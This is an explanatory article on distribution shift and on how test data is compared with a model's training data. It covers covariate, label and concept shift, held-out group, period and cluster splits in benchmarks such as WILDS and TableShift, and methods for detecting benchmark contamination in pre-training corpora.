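# In-domain and out-of-domain evaluation: how test data is compared with a model's training data

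## What distribution shift means, and shift from which training data

In-domain evaluation tests a model on the kinds of data that were well represented in its training data. Out-of-domain evaluation tests it on kinds of data of which the training data contained little or none. Some evaluators add a middle label, moderately out-of-domain, for test data that shares only some relevant features with the training data, and they choose the boundary separately for each study. The labels matter for interpreting scores. If a speech recogniser trained only on one radio station's broadcasts gets 95% of words right on telephone calls, that is stronger evidence of its ability than the same score on more broadcasts from that station. The labels are fairly easy to assign when a model has a single small training set, but much harder for current models, which developers train on large parts of the public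 web and often train again on a smaller dataset.

### Training and test distributions

A labeled example pairs an input x, such as an email, with a label y, such as "spam" or "legitimate". A probability distribution p(x, y) describes how often each pair occurs. The training set is a sample from a distribution p_train, and the test set is a sample from a distribution p_test. Supervised learning assumes by default that these distributions are the same. Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, state the usual form of this assumption, which is that training and test items are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that no draw influences another and all come from one distribution. Distribution shift means that p_train ≠ p_test.

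The joint distribution factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input, and p(x | y) is the probability of an input given its label. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts shifts by the factor that changes.

In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. For example, a spam filter trained on one person's mail and used on another's will receive mail on new subjects from new senders, but the same messages still count as spam.

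In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. Suppose a classifier learned to recognise hair colour from photographs of Italians and is now used in Norway. Blond people look the same in both places, but Norway has more of them. Suppose also that 20% of people in the training data and 60% in the test data are blond, and that a blurry photograph has features three times as common among blond people as among everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the person in the photograph has a 43% chance of being blond in the Italian data and an 82% chance in the Norwegian data. A classifier that assumes the Italian proportions will label such photographs "not blond" and be wrong about four times in five in Norway. So p(y | x) also changes under label shift, as a consequence of the change in p(y), and the category is defined by p(x | y) staying fixed.

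Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so the same input can have a different correct label. Yang, Han and colleagues give the example of asking which team Messi plays for. A model trained before 2023 may answer Paris Saint-Germain, although the correct answer has since become Inter Miami.

The label "out-of-distribution" doesn't specify which of these shifts has happened. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about systems that learn by acting and collecting rewards, where the change may be in the starting state, the observations, the way the environment responds or the reward. The type of shift affects how to interpret a low score. Under pure covariate shift, the relation the model learned still holds, so a good enough model could in principle do well on the new inputs. Under concept shift, even a model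 that learned the old relation perfectly gives wrong answers. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of natural language processing (NLP) research, found that the vast majority of generalisation studies consider covariate shift.

The most common test in machine learning is designed to avoid distribution shift. An evaluator shuffles a dataset, sets a fifth of it aside, trains the model on the rest and scores it on the fifth. Because the split is random, the two parts have the same distribution up to sampling error. If 90% of the items are news articles and 10% are court judgments, both parts will have roughly that mix. The score is then a good estimate of the model's expected accuracy on further draws from p_train, and a model that merely memorised its training items will score poorly. The score does not estimate accuracy on medical notes. It is also a poor guide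 to how the model would do if judgments made up half the workload, since they contribute only a tenth of the average. Measuring either of these requires holding out whole groups of data, such as all the data from one hospital or decade.

### Domain and distribution

A distribution is a mathematical rule that assigns probabilities, while a domain is a recognisable, named kind or source of data, such as newswire, sketches or metal alloys. The textbook definition brings the two very close together. Ramponi and Plank write a domain as D = {X, P(X)}, a feature space together with a probability distribution over it, so any two corpora with different P(X) count as two domains. They add that NLP researchers seldom use the word so strictly, and usually mean whatever type of text a dataset contains, provided it is coherent in topic, style, genre or register. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical)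 language in NLP* (2016) calls the term "overloaded" for this reason.

The everyday sense of "domain" is imprecise. Researchers long treated the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of grammatically annotated English, as the typical example of news text, although it also contains reviews and some prose. Ramponi and Plank leave open whether Twitter is one domain or a set of subdomains. For *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024), several annotators labelled each text by genre and topic, and the published dataset keeps each annotator's labels because such judgements are subjective.

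Mixtures make the difference between the two words concrete. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, describe a training corpus as n domains, often defined by source, with sampling weights k₁, …, kₙ that sum to 1. The training distribution is the weighted sum

P = k₁P₁ + k₂P₂ + … + kₙPₙ

where Pᵢ is the distribution of the i-th domain. Suppose the weights are 90% web pages and 10% computer code, and somebody reverses them. The distribution is now very different, and the list of domains is the same as before. A test set made up entirely of code differs in distribution from either mixture. It is nonetheless in-domain for both in the everyday sense, because both contain a great deal of code.

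Authors still often use out-of-domain and out-of-distribution interchangeably, as Ramponi and Plank do within one survey. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) treats each domain as inducing its own joint distribution P(X, Y), and so calls a test on an unseen domain "out-of-distribution classification". Treating the terms as synonyms does little harm when the domains are few and clearly distinct. It can mislead when the training data is a huge mixed corpus, because nearly every test set differs from the corpus in distribution, but comparatively few contain a kind of data that the corpus lacks.

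### Which training data the shift is measured from

Most current models have at least two sets of training data. Developers first pre-train a general model on a very large and varied body of data, the pre-training corpus. They or their customers may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set for a particular task, such as a few thousand labelled X-rays. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* points out that covariate shift can occur between any two of the pre-training, fine-tuning and test distributions. Anyone who calls a test set in-domain or out-of-domain therefore has to choose the reference data, meaning the training data to compare it with.

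Whether sketches are out-of-domain depends on which training data they are compared with. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the same classes of object. The drawings are out-of-domain relative to ImageNet, so researchers use the two together to test whether a classifier trained on photographs can recognise a drawn dog. But versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, train on LAION, a web-scale collection that includes sketches, paintings and graphics as well as photographs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) calls this "domain contamination". To find out how much of CLIP's performance on such images it explains, the study uses a classifier to separate LAION's natural images from its renditions, so that a model can be trained on one kind alone.

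If CLIP is fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs and then tested on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, the test set is out-of-domain for the fine-tuning set but in-domain for the pre-training corpus. A high score would show that fine-tuning had not erased what the model had learned about drawings. This is useful to know because Yang, Han and colleagues list catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during further training, among the standing problems of such models. The score would not be evidence that a model can generalize to drawings from photographs alone.

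A domain label therefore describes a dataset in relation to one model's training history. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced which datasets went into 22 pre-trained forecasting models. Lag-Llama and Timer were pre-trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand. Moirai was trained on the earlier part of that dataset and tested on the later part. Chronos and TimesFM were tested on it zero-shot, meaning without having been trained on it. No single label for the dataset can be right for all five models, so some evaluators now label each dataset separately for each model.

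To identify a distribution shift, researchers need to know what the model trained on, but many studies don't consider this. The NLP review found a growing share of "assumed" shifts, where a study claims to test generalisation without considering how its test data relates to the data from each stage of training. It attributes this growth to the spread of very large general corpora, many of which only the developer can inspect.

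### An older usage in vision-language research

An earlier literature on models of images and text uses the same two terms in reverse, labelling the pre-training data by how it relates to the test tasks. *UNITER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) pre-trained a model on four collections of images with captions. It called COCO and Visual Genome "in-domain" because most of the field's test tasks, such as answering questions about a picture, build on those two. It called Conceptual Captions and SBU Captions "out-of-domain".

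The in-domain data was similar to the test images by design, without including them. Chen and colleagues removed the validation and test images of the downstream tasks, and matched web addresses to catch further overlaps with another benchmark, Flickr30K. They then compared the two kinds of pre-training data, using the same model and the same training objectives:

| Pre-training data | Sum of five benchmark scores |
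|---|---|
| None | 314.34 |
| In-domain (COCO, Visual Genome) | 400.93 |
| Out-of-domain (Conceptual Captions, SBU Captions) | 396.91 |
| All four | 405.24 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model benefits more from images like those in the tests. The evidence for this is weak. The gap is four points in total across five scores, and on one of the five, finding a Flickr30K image from its caption, the out-of-domain data did better (84.34 against 83.72). The two kinds of data also differ in more than how closely they resemble the tests. The in-domain collections pair 5.6 million texts with only about 200,000 images, while the out-of-domain ones have about 4 million texts, each with its own image.

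Later papers, including *Multi-Grained Vision Language Pre-Training* (2021), adopted the labels as fixed names for the four datasets. In *Seeing Out of tHe bOx*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2021) pre-trained their model SOHO on in-domain data only. They sensibly warned that its scores for matching images with captions were not directly comparable with those of Unicoder-VL, whose developers had used only out-of-domain data. They also describe the out-of-domain datasets as noisier, but noise is a matter of quality and is not necessarily related to how much the data differs from the test data. It helps to check whether an "in-domain dataset" in these papers is a training set or a test set.

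### Leakage and familiarity

Distribution shift violates the "identically distributed" half of the i.i.d. assumption. The other half, independence, can also fail, and then the test score is likely to be too high. Meyer and colleagues distinguish two forms of this failure, direct and indirect leakage. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) illustrates both in a study of rain gauges, along with a third condition that resembles them.

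The pre-training corpus of Chronos includes daily rainfall records from one network of American weather stations. If we test the model by having it forecast 64 days of rain in 2012 at one of those stations, given the 512 days before, the right answer is already in its training data. Having the test items themselves in the training data is called direct leakage, or contamination.

The next case is a gauge whose record is not in the corpus, tested over the same dates. In the study, the typical gauge of this kind is 39 km from the nearest corpus station, well within the width of a weather system, and the corpus also contains a reconstruction of the atmosphere for the same days. The model has therefore trained on other instruments' records of the same storms. For each test window, Yang and colleagues took the highest correlation with the records of the five nearest corpus stations, and the median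 was 0.63. This is indirect leakage, because the training data included records closely related to the test items, though not the test items themselves.

The last case uses the second gauge's readings from June 2024 onwards, after the developers had built the model, so the corpus cannot contain any instrument's record of those storms. The model has still trained on a great deal of American rainfall data and can draw on its general pattern, for instance that roughly three days in four are dry. This is domain familiarity, which means training on the same kind of data as the test set but not on the test items. UNITER's filtered pre-training data gave the same kind of familiarity. The images that Chen and colleagues removed would have been direct leakage if they had stayed in.

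Researchers disagree on whether a model's familiarity with the test domain is a fault in the test. Yang and colleagues think it is debatable whether to count this familiarity as leakage, since the purpose of pre-training is to learn the domain. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested forecasting models on Wikipedia page views from 2026. One family of those models had trained largely on earlier page views. They regard familiarity as a weaker but more durable form of contamination that newer test data does not remove.

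Much of the disagreement arises because people use the score for different purposes. A water company in Ohio that wants a model trained on American rain data needs an in-domain score, provided that no test data leaked into the training data. A researcher testing whether that model can forecast a kind of series absent from its training can't use American rain gauge readings, whatever their date.

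## Splits that hold out a group, a period or a region of the data

Evaluators usually make an out-of-domain test set by withholding every item in an existing dataset that shares some attribute. For example, to estimate how a tumour detector will do at a new hospital, they can collect tissue slides from five hospitals, train on some and test on another. Benchmarks such as DomainBed, WILDS and TableShift made this procedure standard. It keeps the withheld group out of the fine-tuning set, but the group may still resemble the rest of the data, and experiments on crystals have found that it often does.

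### Building the split

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assign each example to a domain, such as the hospital that supplied a tissue slide, and treat the training and test distributions as two weighted mixtures of the same domains. Withholding a hospital means giving it zero weight in training and a positive weight in testing. If every test domain also occurs in training and only the proportions differ, they call the change a subpopulation shift. For one dataset, they train models to recognise toxic online comments and score them separately on comments that mention each of eight demographic groups. A test set of comments about one group is still in-domain, unless that group was very rare in training.

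The Voting task in TableShift is a good example of the whole procedure. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, built 15 prediction tasks from public tables on health, finance, education and politics. The data for Voting come from the American National Election Studies, a series of surveys covering presidential elections from 1948 to 2020, and the model has to predict whether a respondent voted. The attribute is the region of the United States, and the withheld value is the South. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, reused the dataset with 380 features per respondent and these four parts:

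| Part | Region | Respondents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Outside the South | 37,548 | Fitting the model |
| Validation | Outside the South | 4,693 | Choosing the model's settings |
| In-domain test | Outside the South | 4,694 | Score for comparison |
| Out-of-domain test | South | 23,103 | Score on the withheld region |

Gardner and colleagues chose each model's settings by its accuracy on the in-domain validation set, so Southern respondents affected neither the training nor the tuning. They then subtracted in-domain test accuracy from out-of-domain test accuracy to get the "shift gap". For the best standard model on Voting, the gap was −2.58 percentage points with a standard error of 1.6 points, so it is not clearly different from zero.

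The in-domain test set is needed to interpret the model's score on Southern respondents. An accuracy of 80% would be a large drop if the model got 90% on respondents from other regions, but a very small one if it got 81%. A gap does not prove that unfamiliarity caused the errors, since turnout in the South might be harder to predict from these survey answers. Researchers can check this by training a second model with some Southern respondents included and testing it on the remaining Southern respondents. If it does no better than the first model, the first model's errors were not due to a lack of Southern data.

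The choice of attribute can also change how common each label is. One TableShift task is to predict whether borrowers will repay a home equity loan, and it splits them by an outside estimate of their risk. Borrowers with different risk estimates will repay at different rates, so this split almost guarantees label shift. The gap on this task was −22.58 points. Across the benchmark, the size of the gap correlated at about 0.7 with the change in the label distribution. A smaller gap is not always an improvement, because the training methods that reduced it mostly did so by lowering in-domain accuracy, without raising accuracy on the withheld group.

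### Groups, periods and clusters

When data has only a few groups, an evaluator can hold out each one in turn. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz used this leave-one-domain-out design in DomainBed (2020), a collection of image classification tests. One of its datasets, PACS, has about 10,000 images of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. A researcher trains on three styles and tests on the fourth, repeating this until each style has been the test set once. Comparing the results shows whether performance depends on which style was held out. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) apply the same protocol to PACS and three similar datasets in *ODP-Bench*. They say that none of the algorithms designed for new domains has shown a significant improvement over ordinary training.

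WILDS instead fixes one split per dataset, usually with many more groups. Its wildlife photographs come from 323 camera traps. More than 200 of these supply the training set, and the test photographs come from other traps. Its code-completion dataset is split by software repository, and its product-review dataset is split by reviewer.

A temporal split divides the data by date. In the WILDS satellite dataset, a model classifies how a building or piece of land is used. The training images date from before 2013, the test images date from 2016 or later, and the years between are used for validation. Koh and colleagues score each region of the world separately and report the lowest accuracy. A standard model reached 55.3% accuracy in the Americas but 32.8% in Africa, for which the dataset has far fewer images. Splitting by date keeps later examples out of the fine-tuning set, but a model's pre-training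 data may include them unless they are newer than the model.

When data have no convenient attribute to split by, evaluators group items by similarity and hold out whole clusters. WILDS does this with a dataset of 437,929 small molecules, split by scaffold (a cluster of molecules with similar structure). The training set covers more than 40,000 scaffolds, and the test set contains only molecules from other scaffolds.

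These benchmarks can't be used to estimate how often a withheld group is difficult, because their builders selected for difficulty. Koh and colleagues included a dataset only if the shift caused a substantial drop in performance. They list several realistic shifts that didn't, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations and sentiment classification of Yelp reviews by new users. Gardner and colleagues likewise kept only datasets on which strong standard models showed a gap. Estimating how often withheld groups are difficult requires withholding each group in a dataset and reporting all the results.

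### Seven hundred held-out tasks in materials science

In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) removed all materials of one kind from a dataset, trained models on the rest and tested them on the removed materials. They used three databases of computed crystal properties, with about 76,000, 146,000 and one million entries. The models mainly predicted formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. The researchers chose which materials to remove by six criteria. Three were chemical: containing a given element, any element from a given row of the periodic table, or any from a given column. The other three were classes of crystal symmetry, from narrow to broad. They skipped only groups with fewer than 200 test materials, which left over 700 tasks.

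They trained five types of model, from simple collections of decision trees to a language model that reads text descriptions of crystals. They scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the test set's average, and below 0, with no lower limit, for worse ones.

Most of the tasks were easy. When the researchers withheld one element at a time from the Materials Project database, ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds, scored above 0.95 on 85% of the elements. XGBoost, a much simpler model built from decision trees, did so on 68%. On a random split, ALIGNN scored 0.996 and XGBoost scored 0.979. New symmetries were easier still. ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on every withheld space group, the narrowest symmetry class.

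Most of these models receive each element as a set of properties, such as its electronegativity and its position in the periodic table. This lets a model predict the energies of, say, magnesium compounds without having seen one, because magnesium's properties lie among those of elements it has seen. The language model receives only the element's symbol as text, and it was the worst model on most of the withheld-element tasks despite a good in-domain score. Symmetry is also a weak criterion, because a slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into a tetragonal one. Removing all cubic crystals therefore leaves many near-copies in the training set.

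The exceptions were mostly nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. R² was negative for hydrogen and fluorine. Part of the error was a consistent bias. ALIGNN overestimated the energies of hydrogen compounds, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values, so it could rank the compounds fairly well.

Li and colleagues looked at where the test materials lay relative to the training materials to find out why some tasks were hard. They took each material's embedding, a list of numbers the model uses to represent it, with similar materials lying close together. They used a method called UMAP to reduce these lists to positions on a two-dimensional map. They then estimated how densely training materials filled the map around each test material, and counted the test material as inside the training domain if the density exceeded a threshold. For XGBoost, which has no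 learned embeddings, they used its input features.

| Withheld materials | Database | Share inside the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| Containing magnesium | JARVIS | 76% |
| Containing oxygen | JARVIS | 13% |
| Containing hydrogen | OQMD | 13% |
| With five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% |
| Containing an element from the fifth row | Materials Project | 93% |

The map also separated good from bad predictions within a task. R² was above 0.9 for the oxygen compounds inside the training domain and close to 0 for those outside it. Li and colleagues therefore call test data "statistically" out-of-distribution if some attribute is distributed differently than in the training data, and "representationally" out-of-distribution if they fall outside the region that the training data cover. All 700 tasks are statistically out-of-distribution, but in most of them the majority of the test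 data fall inside the region covered by the training data.

The row for five or more elements is relevant to a claim in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023). That paper trained models on simpler materials and presented their success on materials with five or more elements as an emergent ability of large models. The map suggests that the models were interpolating. However, density on the map predicts errors only on average, and the map comes from the model's own representation, so the boundary could fall elsewhere for another model.

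More training data helped on the easy tasks, but on the hard ones it did little or even increased the error. For materials with five or more elements, the error fell steadily as the training set grew. For fluorine compounds in the Materials Project, going from 100 to 100,000 training materials made already poor predictions worse. The largest effect was for hydrogen in OQMD, where the error rose fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to one million materials. The in-domain error kept falling, so anyone looking only at in-domain scores would have thought the extra data improved the model. The researchers did not tune the models separately for each task, so better settings might reduce the damage. Even so, a test set that looks out-of-domain but isn't can make extra data seem more useful for generalisation than it is.

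### When the withheld group is more typical than the rest

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) applied 15 fixed rules to five datasets of crystal properties. Six rules concern composition, such as whether a crystal contains oxygen, and nine concern structure. Each rule divides a dataset in two, and the smaller part becomes the out-of-domain test set. The study excluded splits with too few test items and used four types of neural network on the rest, which gave 264 combinations of dataset, rule and model.

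The error was higher on the withheld group in only 153 of the 264 cases. When ALIGNN was used to predict refractive index, splitting by whether a crystal contains a halogen raised its average error from 0.49 to 1.56. Splitting by whether the crystal contains nitrogen lowered the error from 0.33 to 0.26.

Some of the withheld groups were not unusual. Yu and colleagues summarised each material's composition by 132 statistics about its elements and compared the group averages. In several settings, the withheld high-symmetry crystals were closer to the average of the in-domain data than a random sample of in-domain crystals was. They attribute this to highly symmetric structures tending to sit near the centre of the training distribution, so that the rule selects a dense part of it. The statistics ignore how the atoms are arranged, so the result shows only that the compositions were typical.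 Even so, a rule can label data "out-of-distribution" when they are more typical, on a relevant measure, than the data it keeps. The high-symmetry rule also selects exactly the same crystals as the rule for cubic crystals, so the 15 rules produce only 14 different splits.

MOOD's main purpose was to test 15 methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs, and the best averaged 0.531 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. This may be because the splits are weak or because the networks discard the relevant information. On three of the five datasets, even a classifier trained to distinguish withheld crystals from in-domain ones using their embeddings did no better than chance, including where the two groups differed considerably in composition.

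One proposed remedy is to define the withheld groups by similarity, but the result depends on how similarity is measured. Yu and colleagues also tried an older leave-one-cluster-out method on two datasets, and the error on withheld clusters was no higher than the in-domain error. They name SOAP-LOCO as an alternative that may expose failures their own rules miss. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SOAP-LOCO to make the test more demanding. The method describes the arrangement of neighbours around each atom, combines these descriptions into one list of numbers per material, clusters the materials and withholds each cluster in turn. Neural networks for crystals use the same local arrangements, so properties should be harder to predict for a cluster whose arrangements are unlike those in the training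 data.

Averaged over 12 models, SOAP-LOCO gave the highest error of the six splitting methods on five of six datasets. On the sixth, refractive index, four of the five older methods gave higher errors. The comparison favours SOAP-LOCO, because on five datasets Tan and colleagues chose the number of clusters that maximised its error, while the older methods used a fixed 50 test sets. Using fewer clusters also makes each one larger, which leaves less data for training. The fairest comparison is on the band gap dataset, where SOAP-LOCO and the older cluster method both used five test sets. The average error was 0.669 with SOAP-LOCO and 0.486 with the older method, which is decent evidence that splits based on local arrangements are harder.

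### Tabular foundation models

Loza and colleagues tested nine tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model, on the splits of three TableShift datasets. A tabular foundation model is pre-trained on many tables, real or synthetic. It receives the labelled training rows of a new table as context and predicts the remaining rows without further training. The researchers measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

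The gap ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. It was largest on Childhood Lead, where models predict high levels of lead in children's blood and the children are divided by household poverty. It was intermediate on the home equity loans and smallest on Voting, where two of the models required too much computation to run. Loza and colleagues conclude that performance fell for every model, but their breakdown includes a few negative gaps, where a model scored slightly better on the withheld group. Models pre-trained on real tables scored highest on the withheld groups, but their gaps were no smaller.

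The researchers regard the kind of shift as the main factor. The shift is socioeconomic for Childhood Lead, label shift for the loans and geographic for Voting. The study has only one dataset for each kind, so it can't separate the effect of the shift from other differences between the datasets. The size of the gap also depends on the metric. In the original TableShift results, which used accuracy, the gap was 22.58 points on the loans and 5.12 on Childhood Lead. ROC-AUC is not directly affected by how common the positive cases are, so it leaves out much of the accuracy loss that label shift causes. The withheld groups are also out-of-domain only relative to the context rows, because if a model was pre-trained on real tables, its training data could have included similar records.

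### The case for simple rules

Rule-based splits are still worth using despite these problems. Anyone can understand a rule such as "withhold the South" and check whether the evaluators followed it. Yu and colleagues wrote their rules as fixed functions of the crystal structure, so that other researchers can recreate the splits exactly. A cluster split, by contrast, depends on the chosen description of the data, the number of clusters and often a random starting point. The clusters also seldom have names that would tell a user when to expect the model to perform poorly.

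A rule for splitting data can also match a practical decision. Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field to choose realistic splits. One of their datasets is for estimating household wealth from satellite images. Wealth surveys are expensive and many countries lack them, so a natural plan is to train a model where surveys exist and use it where they don't. Withholding whole countries tests that plan directly. Good results on the withheld countries are useful to an aid agency, whether or not those countries resemble the ones used for training.

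The result would support a claim that the model works in countries like the withheld ones, but not that it can handle places unlike any it has seen. To support the second claim, evaluators can keep the rule and also report how much of the withheld group resembles the training data, as Li and colleagues did for magnesium. The model scored much lower on the 24% of magnesium compounds outside the training domain than on the rest, and a single average would have hidden this.

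## Finding out which test data a model has already seen

An evaluator can withhold data from a region or hospital during fine-tuning, but the pre-training corpus may already contain it. How reliably the evaluator can check this depends on what the model's developer has published. If the corpus is public, the evaluator can search it for the test items. If the developer has only named the corpus's sources, the evaluator can check whether each test dataset came from one of them. If the developer has disclosed nothing, the evaluator has to infer exposure from the model's behaviour, and the methods for doing this are still poor.

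### Searching the corpus for test items

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) ran an influential early search for test items in the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. They had meant to delete every benchmark item from the data before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They then looked for the remaining overlap by flagging any test item that shared 13 consecutive words (a "13-gram") with the training data, and compared GPT-3's score on the whole benchmark with its score on the unflagged items. A lower score on the unflagged items would suggest that contamination had inflated the result.

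They flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores hardly changed. One reason is that much of the overlap did not reveal the answers. They flagged over 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension tests, where a model answers questions about a passage. In every case they inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers.

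The comparison can also mislead when flagged and unflagged items differ in difficulty. GPT-3 scored 3 percentage points lower on the unflagged items of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. But a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, had a similar drop, so Brown and colleagues suspected that the flagged items were easier. Harder flagged items could instead hide the effect of memorisation.

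The length of the matching sequence is a compromise. Short sequences often match by accident. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, using the Pile, an open collection of text with a portion withheld for testing. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the withheld Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training portion, compared with 76.9% for computer code. Long sequences seldom match by accident, but changing a single word prevents a match.

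In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a tool for searching much larger corpora, 46 terabytes of open text in total. It covers the Pile, a filtered set of web pages called DCLM-baseline, and snapshots from Common Crawl, an archive of the public web. Reading all of this for every query would take far too long, so the tool uses an index of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, which lets a computer count them without reading the rest. The compressed index is 44% of the size of the text, and building it took 50 days on one machine.

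To check a test item, Xu and colleagues cut it into overlapping sequences of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and search for each sequence. The overlap score is

η = (number of sequences found in the corpus) / (number of sequences in the item)

They call an item clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between. They applied this to 24 benchmarks, using at most 1,000 items from each. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for five of them:

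| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Common Crawl 2025-05 | Common Crawl 2025-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

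Contamination rates vary so much between corpora that a benchmark has no single rate. SQuAD's 40.1% is relevant to a model trained on DCLM-baseline, but not to one trained only on the Pile. That figure also refers to passages, because Xu and colleagues searched for the passages of reading-comprehension tests, not the questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 10% means three of them.

Xu and colleagues also had a language model compare the dirty items with the pages where they occurred. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the items appeared with the correct answer, in the same form as in the benchmark, and 10.9% appeared without the answer. About 1% were accidental matches, such as the test question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also occurs in an unrelated dialogue.

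### Reworded text, images and measurements

*Infini-gram mini* finds only exact matches, including capitalisation. *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* (2023) criticises overlap matching in general for missing paraphrases and interrupted matches. For example, a question of 30 five-letter words gives 22 sequences of 50 characters. If a website copied the question but replaced the tenth word, 9 of the sequences would no longer match, and η would be 13/22, or 59%. If the website also replaced the twentieth word, only 4 sequences would match, and η would be 18%. The question would then count as clean, although 28 of its 30 words are unchanged.

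Looser searches catch some test sentences that an exact search misses. *WinoWhat* (2025) combines exact search with a language model. For each test sentence, it finds the longest sequence that also occurs in the corpus and extracts about 100 words around each occurrence. The language model then checks whether each extract contains the whole sentence. This recovers sentences interrupted by stray characters, such as codes for line breaks.

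*BenchMarker* (2026) searches the web instead of a corpus, on the assumption that a question found online is probably in at least one model's training data. A web search engine also returns near matches, and on the validation questions it was more accurate than exact search with Infini-gram, the predecessor of Xu and colleagues' tool. However, the comparison tested how well each method could tell whether a question exists online, which favours a search engine. A page found today may also be newer than the model.

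Images need approximate matching because resizing or recompressing a picture changes its stored values. Evaluators can compute an embedding for each image, find the training images closest to each test image, and treat pairs closer than a chosen distance as copies. If the cut-off is too loose, two different photographs of the same landmark count as copies, and if it is too strict, the search misses cropped versions.

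For measurements, the evaluator can compare the numbers after converting them to the same units. In a rain-gauge study, Yang and colleagues converted between tenths of a millimetre and hundredths of an inch, and found 299 of the 300 test windows in Chronos's training files, with every day matching. A long run of matching readings is very unlikely to be a coincidence, unless nearly all of them are zero.

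### Tracing where datasets came from

Developers of forecasting models often name the datasets they trained on. Meyer and colleagues used this information in their lineage audit of 22 models. They first published the audit in October 2025, and the revised version includes models that appeared at leading machine learning venues up to January 2026. They sorted each model's datasets into three roles: data used only for pre-training, data split by date into training and test parts, and data reserved for zero-shot testing. To do this, they had to read papers and appendices carefully, and sometimes source code.

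Only 6% of the 401 datasets identified, about 24, had never been in any model's pre-training or fine-tuning data. Only those could, in principle, support a zero-shot comparison of all 22 models. For a given collection of datasets, this share can only fall as new models are released, since each may train on datasets that earlier models did not use.

Comparing dataset names is not enough, because people rename, rescale and resample datasets when they republish them. One record of electricity use appears as "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", "Electricity" and "ECL" in different collections. "Elecdemand" is part of "Australian Electricity Demand" with every value divided by 1,000. Different datasets can also look the same. Two collections contain ride-share data for the same year and cite the same source, but one has Uber's trips and the other has Lyft's.

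Tracing test data to a model's training data can be hard, as one solar power dataset shows. Chronos's pre-training corpus includes solar power data for all American states, at five-minute and one-hour intervals. GIFT-Eval, a benchmark for forecasting models, tests on data for Alabama only, taken from another repository, at four intervals from ten minutes to a week. The developers of two later models, TiRex and Toto, noticed the connection and left the dataset out as a precaution. TiRex's developers noted that it is difficult to verify that the copies are identical.

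Meyer and colleagues also found published comparisons that had used leaked data by mistake. The benchmark FoundTS (2024) included three test datasets that were in the pre-training data of TimesFM, UniTS and TTM. Saravanan and colleagues (2024) tested models on the Electricity dataset, which all of the pre-trained models had trained on. Montet and colleagues (2025) used Spanish energy data that was in the pre-training data of the models they tested. Chronos had an error of 4.85 on that dataset, against 8.10 for the best model without such pre-training. Leakage may account for some of this difference, but Chronos could also be the better forecaster, and we can't tell which from this comparison.

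### Inferring membership from the loss

When there is no corpus or list to consult, evaluators can try membership inference, which uses a model's responses to guess whether a given item was in its training data. A language model learns by raising the probability it gives to each next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. Its loss on a text x of m tokens is

L(x) = −(1/m) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

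Researchers use the word "attack" for a method of testing whether a text was in a model's training data. The simplest attack measures the model's loss on the text, which is low when the model predicts the text well, and classifies the text as training data if the loss is below some threshold.

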